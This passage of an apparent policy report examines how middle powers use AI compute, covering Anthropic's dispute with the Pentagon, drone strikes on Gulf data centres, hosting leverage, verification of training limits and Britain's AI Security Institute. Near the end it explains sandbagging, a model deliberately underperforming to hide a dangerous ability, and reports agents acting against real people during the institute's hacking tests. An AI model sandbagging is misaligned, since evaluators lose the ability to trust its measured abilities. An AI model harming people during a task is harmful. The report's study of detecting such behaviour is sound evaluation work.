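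Replacing the American supply of intelligence has taken much longer. In January 2026 President Macron said that France now provided two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. A month earlier Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, had said that the country remained critically dependent on Washington for satellite imagery and early warning, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), citing the Financial Times. Both may be right, because Ukraine could receive most of its intelligence from France and still depend on the United States for the warning it needs to shoot down missiles.

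A military can replace a foreign AI model more easily than foreign satellites. If it has chips, it can install an open-weight model within days, whereas launching satellites takes years. A sensible ministry would therefore buy enough chips to run its own analysis and buy images from several countries. Imagery companies at home or in nearby allies, such as ICEYE, may do more for its independence than a larger data centre.

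The pause also shows that an ally can withhold support selectively. Washington distinguished between attack and defence, and it could do the same with AI by letting an ally keep using a model to repair its software but not one to plan strikes. Such a restriction would be easier to justify publicly than a complete cut-off, and therefore more likely.

### When a company refuses a use

Anthropic's contracts with the Defense Department prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three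 days to accept a similar term.

Amodei refused, arguing in a statement on 26 February that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do. He also offered to keep the models available while the department moved to another supplier.

The department formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, the first time it had applied that label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Three days later it ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting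 of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The Pentagon chose to remove Claude; Anthropic did not cut off its access. But the appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Anthropic replied to that kind of criticism in March, saying that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

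Anthropic's contract terms would not have stopped an operation partway through. But developers train models to refuse some requests, and nobody can predict every request that will trigger a refusal. A model might refuse to write code that a cyber unit needs to test an enemy's network. Running the model on an air-gapped or domestic site does not prevent this, because the refusals are part of the weights.

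An allied ministry would have less influence over an American developer than the Pentagon has. The Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct American companies. Amodei pointed out that this contradicted the Pentagon's other threat, since one treated Claude as essential to security and the other as a security risk. A Dutch or Japanese ministry could make neither threat with much effect. It can, however, buy from several developers, as the Pentagon does, so that it already has another model if it has a dispute with one.

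Such a dispute can also affect companies in other countries. Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, though the judge in San Francisco later blocked the order. A European arms maker with Pentagon contracts might have had to give up Claude even though its own government had no dispute with Anthropic.

A ministry can retrain an open-weight model to remove refusals that get in its way. A domestic developer may set its own limits, but these would at least be subject to the country's laws and courts. Either way, the ministry takes on the work that the developer's safeguards did before. If Amodei is right about reliability, removing a restriction on autonomous weapons gives the ministry legal freedom but does not make the weapons work. The ministry would have to test the model itself, and few middle powers have many people who can do that.

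### When an enemy strikes the building

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. It attributed the damage to drones the next day, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

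The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. At one Emirati site, firefighters cut off the generators as well as the mains supply, leaving it without backup power, 404 Media reported. Amazon expected a long recovery. Businesses, banks and government bodies lost services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

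Cloud companies divide each region into *availability zones*, groups of data centres with separate power and networks, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others running. Customers in the Emirates reported outages in two zones of the same region. The design works well against accidents, which rarely affect two zones at once, but an enemy can choose to attack several together.

The strikes may also have had a military purpose. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations. That could be an excuse made afterwards, but the connection is plausible. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS. The military has not disclosed whether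 the strikes affected that system.

Emirati banks and delivery companies suffered in a war between other countries, possibly because they shared a supplier with one side's armed forces. Under the laws of war, a data centre that does military work can become a lawful target, so storing hospital records alongside military planning exposes the records to attack. Separate buildings cost more, but they give an enemy less reason and less excuse to hit the civilian one.

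Hosting for the sake of bargaining power adds to the danger, because a site large enough to matter to an American developer is also a conspicuous target for the United States' enemies. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became nineteen times more expensive after fighting broke out, reaching $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring $1 billion of equipment would cost $50 million. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude war. A ministry that owns its site may not buy insurance, but the state would then have to pay for the whole loss.

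### Where to put the machines

No single location protects against all three kinds of failure. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | An ally withholds support | The developer restricts a use | An enemy strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud region of an American company | Service may stop at once | Restriction applies | Service survives for customers who can move to another region |
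| Air-gapped American cloud on a home base | Keeps running without updates | Restriction applies | Everything is lost if it is the only site |
| Open-weight or domestic model on several home sites | Keeps running, but foreign images and new chips may stop | The ministry or its own courts decide | Some capacity survives |
| Backup in a third country | Keeps running if that country stays friendly | Depends on the model | Survives, but needs working links abroad |
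| Small units with the forces | Keep running with the model already installed | Depends on the model | The enemy has to find each one |

**Dispersal.** A country that spreads its capacity over *n* equal sites and wants to survive the loss of any *m* of them has to buy more than it needs, in the following proportion:

- capacity to buy ÷ capacity needed = n ÷ (n − m)

Suppose a defence ministry's work takes 10 megawatts, about what 100,000 simultaneous AI agents would need on DeepSeek V4 Pro. With two sites of 10 megawatts each, the ministry could lose one and still do all its work. With five sites of 3.3 megawatts each, it could lose two, and it would need to buy only about 1.7 times the capacity it uses instead of twice. The smaller sites are also easier to hide on existing bases. But sites that depend on the same substation count as one, since an enemy can disable them all by hitting it.

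Dispersing compute across several sites gives less protection against an enemy with many weapons. During the pause in US intelligence sharing in March 2025, Russia launched 261 missiles and drones at Ukraine in a single night. An attacker with that many weapons can hit all five of a country's sites if it knows where they are, so dispersal also needs secrecy and air defence.

More sites also mean more guards, more cleared staff and more places for a spy to get in. This matters most for closed models, because a developer reluctant to place its weights in one foreign building is unlikely to agree to several. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so a thief can steal only the ministry's data. A ministry can therefore run an open-weight model at many sites, but will probably have to keep a closed frontier model at one or two heavily guarded ones.

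According to Brookings, an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. A ministry should protect these before thickening the walls around the chips, and should keep spare parts, because buyers already wait a long time for power equipment. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground sites, jamming and air defence as options, but warns that all are expensive and may fail against repeated waves of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. Hardening makes more sense for a few small military sites than for a one-gigawatt campus, which no government could put underground at a reasonable price.

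**Backups in allied countries.** *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that AWS recommended that its customers move their work to other regions after the strikes. Moving is much easier for customers that already have a copy of their data abroad. Laws that require data to stay in the country, often passed in the name of security, can prevent them from keeping one. A ministry could allow encrypted copies abroad in peacetime and hold the keys itself.

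Storing a copy of a model is cheap, since even a large model's weights fit on a few disks, but the chips to run it are expensive. A government might therefore keep copies of its data and models in an allied country and pay for an option on computing capacity there, which it would use only in an emergency. The agreement should also protect the copies from the ally's courts and police. Estonia's 2017 agreement with Luxembourg gave its backup of state databases there protection similar to an embassy's.

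For a European country choosing an ally to host its backup, the United States is the safest from missiles and has by far the most compute, but it suspended support for Ukraine. A neighbour may be more dependable but within range of the same weapons. A European country far from the likely front, such as Portugal for Poland, seems a reasonable compromise. Two governments could also host each other's backups, giving both a reason to keep their promises.

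Allies could also share a fallback developer. Leicht suggests that European countries might jointly keep a company such as Mistral in business for this purpose, but is generally wary of national champions because governments tend to protect them by forcing everyone to use worse products. Defence contracts may avoid some of that harm, since they give the company a steady customer without obliging banks and factories to buy from it. The allies would need to grant the company's staff security clearances and test its models on military work well before a crisis.

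Suppliers already sell portable versions of their clouds that work offline. Constellation Research's *NATO to deploy Google Distributed Cloud* describes Google's version as a disconnected "cloud in a box", often used in edge locations far from any large data centre. A headquarters can load a model, maps and recent intelligence before it moves, keep working if it loses contact, and exchange data when the link returns. A small open-weight model can run on as few as two chips, so losing one portable unit removes little capacity.

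The enemy might capture a unit, so the unit should carry only the data its users need and a model whose loss would not matter. That favours open-weight models again, though a NATO army may not want a Chinese one in a command post. The intelligence stored on a unit also goes out of date within hours of losing contact, even though the model works as well as before.

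## Using hosted capacity to influence AI rules

Some supporters of domestic compute expect it to bring influence over AI rules as well as a safer supply of compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, for example, expect hosts to have "a substantial say" over safety tests and permitted uses, and more weight in negotiations over international standards.

To influence AI rules through the data centers it hosts, a country needs legal power over what happens inside them, and it has to use that power without driving investors away. It also needs AI companies to respond by changing how they build or run their models, rather than moving the work to another country.

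### The powers a host could use

A host could require a licence for every large AI site, with safety as a condition. It could require developers to report large training runs, which laws usually measure in *operations*, the individual calculations that chips perform. It could make cloud companies check their customers' identity, as banks do, so that nobody can rent thousands of chips anonymously. It could also send inspectors, though encryption would limit what they learned, or attach conditions to planning consent and grid connections.

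The United States has tried two of these. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and told the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The department had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Middle powers have few powers that depend on hosting:

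| Power | In force in a middle power | Proposed or abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Safety licences for large AI sites | None known, only ordinary building and environmental permits | None known |
| Reports of large training runs | EU developers and foreign ones selling there must notify the Commission above 10²⁵ operations | American order, revoked in 2025 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | None known for AI safety | American draft rule of 2024, never finished |
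| Inspection | The EU can demand access to a model to test it, wherever it runs | British amendment of October 2026 |
| Conditions on power or planning | Widely available, mostly for energy and land use | British researchers' proposal on renewable power |
| Emergency shutdown | The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model from its market | British amendment on data centres |

The EU's powers over models come from its market, so they would be the same if Europe had no data centres. The one reporting rule that depends on location requires data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use. The EU could use the same reporting system to collect information about AI.

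Britain is considering several of the powers, mostly through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would make data centres regulated infrastructure and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In TheyWorkForYou's record of the committee debate, *Clause 13* (2026), the minister explains that operators would give regulators basic details such as names and addresses. These provisions concern the security of the building, and regulators would not learn from them which models the chips are training. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the provisions also need further regulations before they take effect.

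Ministers and members of parliament have since tried to add stronger powers. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports on an August amendment that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to stop using a supplier or disable equipment already installed. The government would not have to name the supplier. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems.

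The Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, had already drafted a detailed version, which Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs also signed. A minister could order a data centre to shut down, or to switch off an AI system, if the system had contributed to a breach or failure of important networks that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and rehearse a shutdown. But the amendment covers only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so on a strict reading, a model still in training or used only internally by its developer would not trigger the power.

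None of this had become law by November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what British rules lacked, including a power to obtain access to models, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop a dangerous system. Britain's existing data centres had not given it any of these.

The government's own AI amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates to 19 October, doesn't rely on hosting either. Smith (2026), in the critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could come under these powers because a British energy company or data centre uses its model. A Californian company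 with no chips in Britain could therefore be covered, while a company that trained a model in Essex and sold it only abroad might not be.

### Moving the regulated work elsewhere

Suppose a host forbids a developer to run models on its territory that have not passed a safety test. The developer can run the untested models in another country and fill the host's site with work that the rule doesn't affect. It can avoid the rule completely if:

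- *x* ≤ 1 − *s*

Here *x* is the share of the developer's computing that the rule affects, and *s* is the share of its compute located in the host country. If the host has 5 per cent of a developer's compute, its rule forces a change only when the affected work makes up more than 95 per cent of the developer's computing.

Middle powers would have limited leverage even if they acted together. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that countries other than the United States and China have about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute. If they all adopted the same rule, and each developer's chips were distributed across countries in the same proportions as the world's, the rule would constrain only work that needed more than 82 per cent of a developer's compute. The United States, with 72 per cent of the world's compute, could restrict any work that needed more than 28 per cent.

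The formula assumes that work can move freely, which is not always true. If the law requires hospital records to stay in the country, a developer that wants the hospitals' business has to process them there, under the host's rules. But in that case the host's influence comes from its customers and data laws, not from the data centre itself. Large training runs can also run in fewer places, because they need a great many chips at one site or a few closely linked ones. If the Emirates complete their five-gigawatt campus, they will own one of the few suitable sites, and developers will find it harder to avoid their rules on training.

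Most countries are not in that position. The largest training clusters are in the United States, and a developer chooses the site before a run begins, so it can avoid a strict country without moving anything. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that copyright law may already make frontier training difficult in some places. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the British company Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs. In 2025 Getty dropped its claim about the training, partly because it had little evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

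Rules on inference sites are also hard to target at a country's own residents, because a site's users may live anywhere. An Emirati rule about what models running in the country may answer would cover an Indian user whose request went to Abu Dhabi, but not an Emirati whose request went to Virginia. A host that wants to protect its own people therefore has to regulate the service they use, which it can do without owning any chips.

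### How competition for investment weakens rules

Companies choose sites mainly by speed, so any rule that adds a delay is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt site in the United States about $178 million. In their ranking, the Emirates has the largest advantage over the United States, worth about $350 million on a site of that size. A safety review that delayed construction by six months would use up most of that advantage.

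Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe data centre developers in the United States avoiding obstacles by choosing friendly states, often far from big cities. Countries competing for the same projects face the same pressure to keep their rules light. But voters can also push for stricter rules. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which all welcomed data centres in the past, have proposed bills to block new ones.

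Governments can reduce delays by doing their checks during construction. At a large Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, construction and air-quality permitting went ahead at the same time, and nearly 500 megawatts were running within eighteen months. Governments can also offer faster approval to projects that meet their conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend this, with conditions such as using clean energy, paying for new power plants or cutting consumption when the grid is under strain. A government could add a requirement to keep records of large training runs. If faster approval saved a year, the developer would probably accept such a cheap condition.

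This seems the most realistic way to turn hosting into influence, but governments have so far treated data centres as a question of land and electricity. All the conditions that Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest concern energy, the local economy or the grid. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), covers British policy in chapters on planning, energy, water and resilience.

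Investment can also give the investor's government influence over the host's rules. Washington let its technology deal with Britain stall over Britain's digital services tax and online safety law. A government that badly wants American data centres will find it harder to keep rules that Washington dislikes. A buildout meant to increase a country's influence over AI rules may therefore reduce it.

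### What a large market achieves without compute

The EU has less than 5 per cent of the world's compute but the strictest rules on frontier developers of any middle power. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, describes the EU's AI Act as the first binding rules aimed at frontier companies. The Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover.

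The Act also addresses the problem Getty faced in London. Developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the Act's preamble extends this duty to models trained in other countries, so moving training to Texas doesn't exempt a developer that wants to sell in Germany.

South Korea also has little compute, but its AI law, in force since January, sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. A large market isn't enough to produce such rules, since Japan's economy is more than twice the size of South Korea's and its 2025 AI law contains no penalties. The EU and South Korea have influence because they have customers developers want to keep and parliaments that were willing to legislate.

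Developers can respond to a market's rules by releasing models there late. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act cannot explain the British delays. If the two markets were otherwise alike, rules found only in the EU would account for about 4 of its 11 points. Although the markets differ, the figures suggest that most of the delay has other causes, such as privacy law or the ordinary work of launching abroad. Delays could become more common while chips are scarce, because a developer that has to turn customers away loses little by launching last in a difficult market.

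Market rules mostly cover models that a company sells, but some of the greatest risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, for instance to build its next model. A country that hosts such a model could in principle regulate it even if nobody there could buy it. This is the best argument that hosting compute gives a country influence beyond what a large market provides. However, developers regard research on new models as their most sensitive work and have the least reason to do it abroad, so a strict host is unlikely to attract it.

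### What the Emirates have gained

The United Arab Emirates is in nearly the opposite position to the EU, with plans for a great deal of compute but a population of about 11 million. Hosting has brought it chips, investment and a better position under American export controls. There is no public sign that a developer has changed its safety tests or general usage rules because the Emirates asked. OpenAI offers partner countries a locally adapted ChatGPT, but the adaptations apply only in the country concerned.

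So far most of the influence has gone in the other direction. In May 2025 the White House announced that the Emirates had committed to align their national security regulations more closely with American ones, including protections against the diversion of American technology. The Emirates made this commitment to obtain American chips.

The Emirates may not have tried to do more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe regulatory processes in the Gulf as "swift or nonexistent", which is a large part of what attracts developers. The first 200 megawatts of OpenAI's site are also due only this year, so the country has had little time to use them. Its experience shows that hosting does not automatically bring influence over rules. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the Emirates made demands, although each demand would reduce the advantage that brought the companies there.

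### Checking an agreement to limit training

Compute hosts could matter more in an international agreement than in a national law. Suppose governments agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size without passing specified tests. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and help to estimate its power, but they can't reliably show whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. Inspectors would need to count the chips, see how they are connected and read records of what they computed.

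In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check whether developers follow rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build a large cluster in secret.

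A rough calculation shows how much time inspectors would have. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it might average 40 per cent of that in a real training run:

- days of training = operations ÷ (chips × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400)

At that rate, 100,000 chips, the planned size of one EU gigafactory, would take about three days to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a month to reach 10²⁶. An inspector who visited once a year could miss the whole run, so the agreement would need continuous records.

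The same formula can be used to work out which countries would have to join. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi, at about 180,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 16 days. If the agreed limit were that low, the Emirates could offer every developer a way around it, so the other parties would need the country to join. If the limit were 10²⁸ operations, the same chips would need more than four years, and the agreement could work without the Emirates. A medium-sized host therefore has a claim to a place in negotiations over a low limit that a country without compute lacks. Washington could close the same loophole by controlling the supply of chips, however, which weakens the host's claim.

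Countries without much compute could still help as neutral parties. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to spend about $10 million on research into the role of middle powers, lists verifying agreements as one thing these countries could do. The United States and China would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and might accept Swiss or Singaporean ones more readily. Singapore has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Nuclear diplomacy has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is based in neutral Austria.

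A neutral country could also provide the chips inspectors need to repeat parts of a training run. Repeating a thousandth of a run of 10²⁸ operations would take 10,000 chips about a month. But developers who hesitate to place weights in an allied country would be unlikely to send them to a neutral one that their rivals could also enter, so inspectors would probably have to bring their own machines to the developer's site. Either way, the neutral state would need little compute, but it would have to be highly trusted. Hosting a gigawatt of American-owned data centres would not help it do this work and would make China less likely to see it as neutral.

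### The Manchester Compact and middle-power diplomacy

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham announced the aim of a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which the G20 group of large economies will be asked to agree to during Britain's 2027 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

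Britain brings the chair of the G20 and the expertise of its AI Security Institute to this offer, but no data centres. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The independent checks would require access to developers' models, which Britain hopes to obtain by agreement.

The British government wants an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require. This order makes some sense because a national rule may only move work elsewhere or delay releases, while a common rule leaves developers fewer places to go. But it also makes Britain's policy depend on the slowest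 participant. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. An agreement among only the other G20 members would cover little of the world's frontier training. In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested that rapid progress might become politically possible only after a crisis. Burnham has pointed to an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack in November that forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The attack has made AI governance a higher priority in London, but nothing suggests it has changed minds in Washington or Beijing.

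Middle powers could also set standards among themselves. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that they are increasingly aware of the need to cooperate. In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, Turobov (2025) proposes a coalition of Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Turobov argues that a state needs control of data and infrastructure to audit AI systems and shape standards. Yet the proposed coalition's bargaining power comes mainly from its customers, since members would recognise one another's safety assessments and create a large common market for products that met their standards. A government can also write a right to audit into a contract for a system that runs abroad, though that right is harder to enforce.

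British legislation may hinder such a group. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to limit international information sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That would exclude Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which make up half of Turobov's coalition, as well as China, whose trust a broker would need.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that countries can have influence without hosting compute, because a great power's strategy may suffer if its partners refuse to adopt its rules or turn to its rival. Middle powers would have to be willing to refuse together to use this influence, but recently they have tended to join American-led efforts instead. Brookings counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains covering minerals,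 chips, compute and models. Japan and South Korea joined early. The EU joined in late June 2026, despite France's initial opposition and within weeks of the directive that cut EU citizens off from Anthropic's best models.

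## Influence over how models are tested and aligned

A model's behaviour depends mostly on choices that the developer's staff make before anyone else sees the model, rather than on laws and treaties. Some officials hope that spending on compute will also give their countries a say in those choices. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that Oliver Ilott, a director general in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued at a London conference in June 2026 that investments such as the government's new AI hardware plan would earn the country a seat at the global table.

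### What developers decide

Developers collect examples of good responses, or have people and other models grade responses against written principles. They then adjust the model's weights to make responses like the good examples or the highly graded ones more likely. Many now publish the principles in a *model spec*, a document that describes how the model should behave. A spec can set out whose instructions the model follows when a business and its customer want different things, which requests it refuses and how it discusses contested politics. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

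Developers also choose most of the tests. Before a release, they check whether the model can help with hacking or biological weapons, whether it deceives its users and how easily people can get round its safeguards. They decide which results justify adding safeguards, releasing the model only to selected customers (as with Mythos Preview) or not releasing it at all.

Staff and executives at a handful of companies make nearly all decisions about how models are tested and aligned. The US government has become the strongest outside influence on the American companies, through its preview of unreleased models and its dispute with Anthropic over military use. Chinese regulators require public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". No middle power has comparable influence over a frontier developer.

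### How Britain gets to test unreleased models

Britain has come closest to taking part in the testing and alignment of models. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests models before companies release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. Even so, DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had access agreements with the major developers and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

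The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for it, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute, which it shares with universities and start-ups. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees it a dedicated share of this compute to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and analyse risks. The institute decides how to use its share, but the guarantee doesn't specify a number of chips.

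The clearest result is that companies have fixed vulnerabilities the institute found. In March 2026 a minister told parliament that its tests had found a large number, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints the answer). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number in the dozens. The institute has also influenced how others test by giving away its evaluation software, Inspect, which several national institutes use, including the American one. Ten governments and blocs, among them Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, now belong to a network of such institutes. The network finished its first joint guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

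This influence is real but limited to a narrow part of the process. Fixing a weak safeguard helps a developer do what it already intended to do. The minister did not claim that any company had rewritten its principles or cancelled a release on the institute's advice. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any wish to mandate requirements and offers the institute's expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards.

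### How much of this rests on compute

Compute seems to have mattered little at first in getting the institute access to developers' models. The institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024, but Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that is now Britain's most powerful public system for AI, did not open fully until July 2025. Developers more likely gave the institute access because of its expertise and its place inside a friendly government.

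The AI Security Institute already needs money to pay for closed models' output more than it needs its own chips, and the amounts are growing. It found that raising the limit on how much compute an agent may use changes both the agent's measured ability and the apparent pace of frontier progress. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

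Suppose the institute gives an agent 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, and every attempt produces 10 million output tokens. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million, the test costs $1 million, excluding input tokens. Ten times as many output tokens per attempt would raise the cost to $10 million, roughly a tenth of the institute's annual budget. Developers may waive the charge, but the institute would then depend on them for how much testing it can do as well as for access to the model.

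Domestic chips help much more with tests of open-weight models. In one such test, the AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. This measurement is more systematic than Leicht's estimate of six to nine months, but it covers only hacking tasks.

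Some tests require deep access to a model, which neither money nor chips can buy. One example is testing for *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately underperforms in a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. Researchers at the institute tried ten ways of detecting it in a game where one team hid the behaviour and another looked for it. According to the programme of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*, the methods may not be reliable enough, and better ones require deep access that outside evaluators often lack. Evaluators would need to study the model's weights or retrain it, which they cannot do if they can only send it requests.

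A government could in principle ask for such access to a copy already running within its borders, which the developer might find easier than sending its weights to a government laboratory. But a developer with secrets to protect would probably invite the evaluators to its own offices instead. Hosting therefore adds little unless the access agreement already provides for this kind of test.

A tester can also lose trust through its own mistakes. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents acted against real people during one of them, and resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter controls.

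### When Washington asked developers to wait

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official who said the aim was to secure American systems first and that the developers were "American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

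The request came even though the institute had the same staff, budget and chips as before, and large American investments in data centres were under way in Britain. It seems to have been enough that the companies were American and that their government wanted to go first.

Washington reversed its position after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that developers could again share models with Britain before release. Diplomacy probably contributed more to the reversal than hardware, since the two governments had been in direct contact and Britain had made no new offer of compute. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that Britain was meanwhile preparing to call for international regulation, so the government evidently did not feel that it had to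 stay silent in return for access.

The episode leaves Britain better placed than other middle powers. Washington also has a reason to keep the arrangement, because British testers find flaws in models that American agencies use. But this incentive depends on the institute's results, and it weakens if the American centre becomes equally good. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and should develop work that does not depend on it, such as methods for verifying AI agreements and for tracing what AI agents do.

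### Public compute for safety research

A country can also influence alignment by making discoveries that developers use. The institute has used Isambard-AI since its earliest pilot phase, for work ranging from everyday coding to large training jobs. According to the OECD, the machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as powerful as one H100.

The table compares OpenAI's compute with that of this machine and of the British public pool after its planned twentyfold expansion, again assuming that chips reach 40 per cent of their top speed.

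| | H100-equivalents | Time for a training run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, all chips on one run | about 5,400 | about a year and a half |
| British public AI compute planned for 2030 | about 110,000 | about four weeks |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | under two days |

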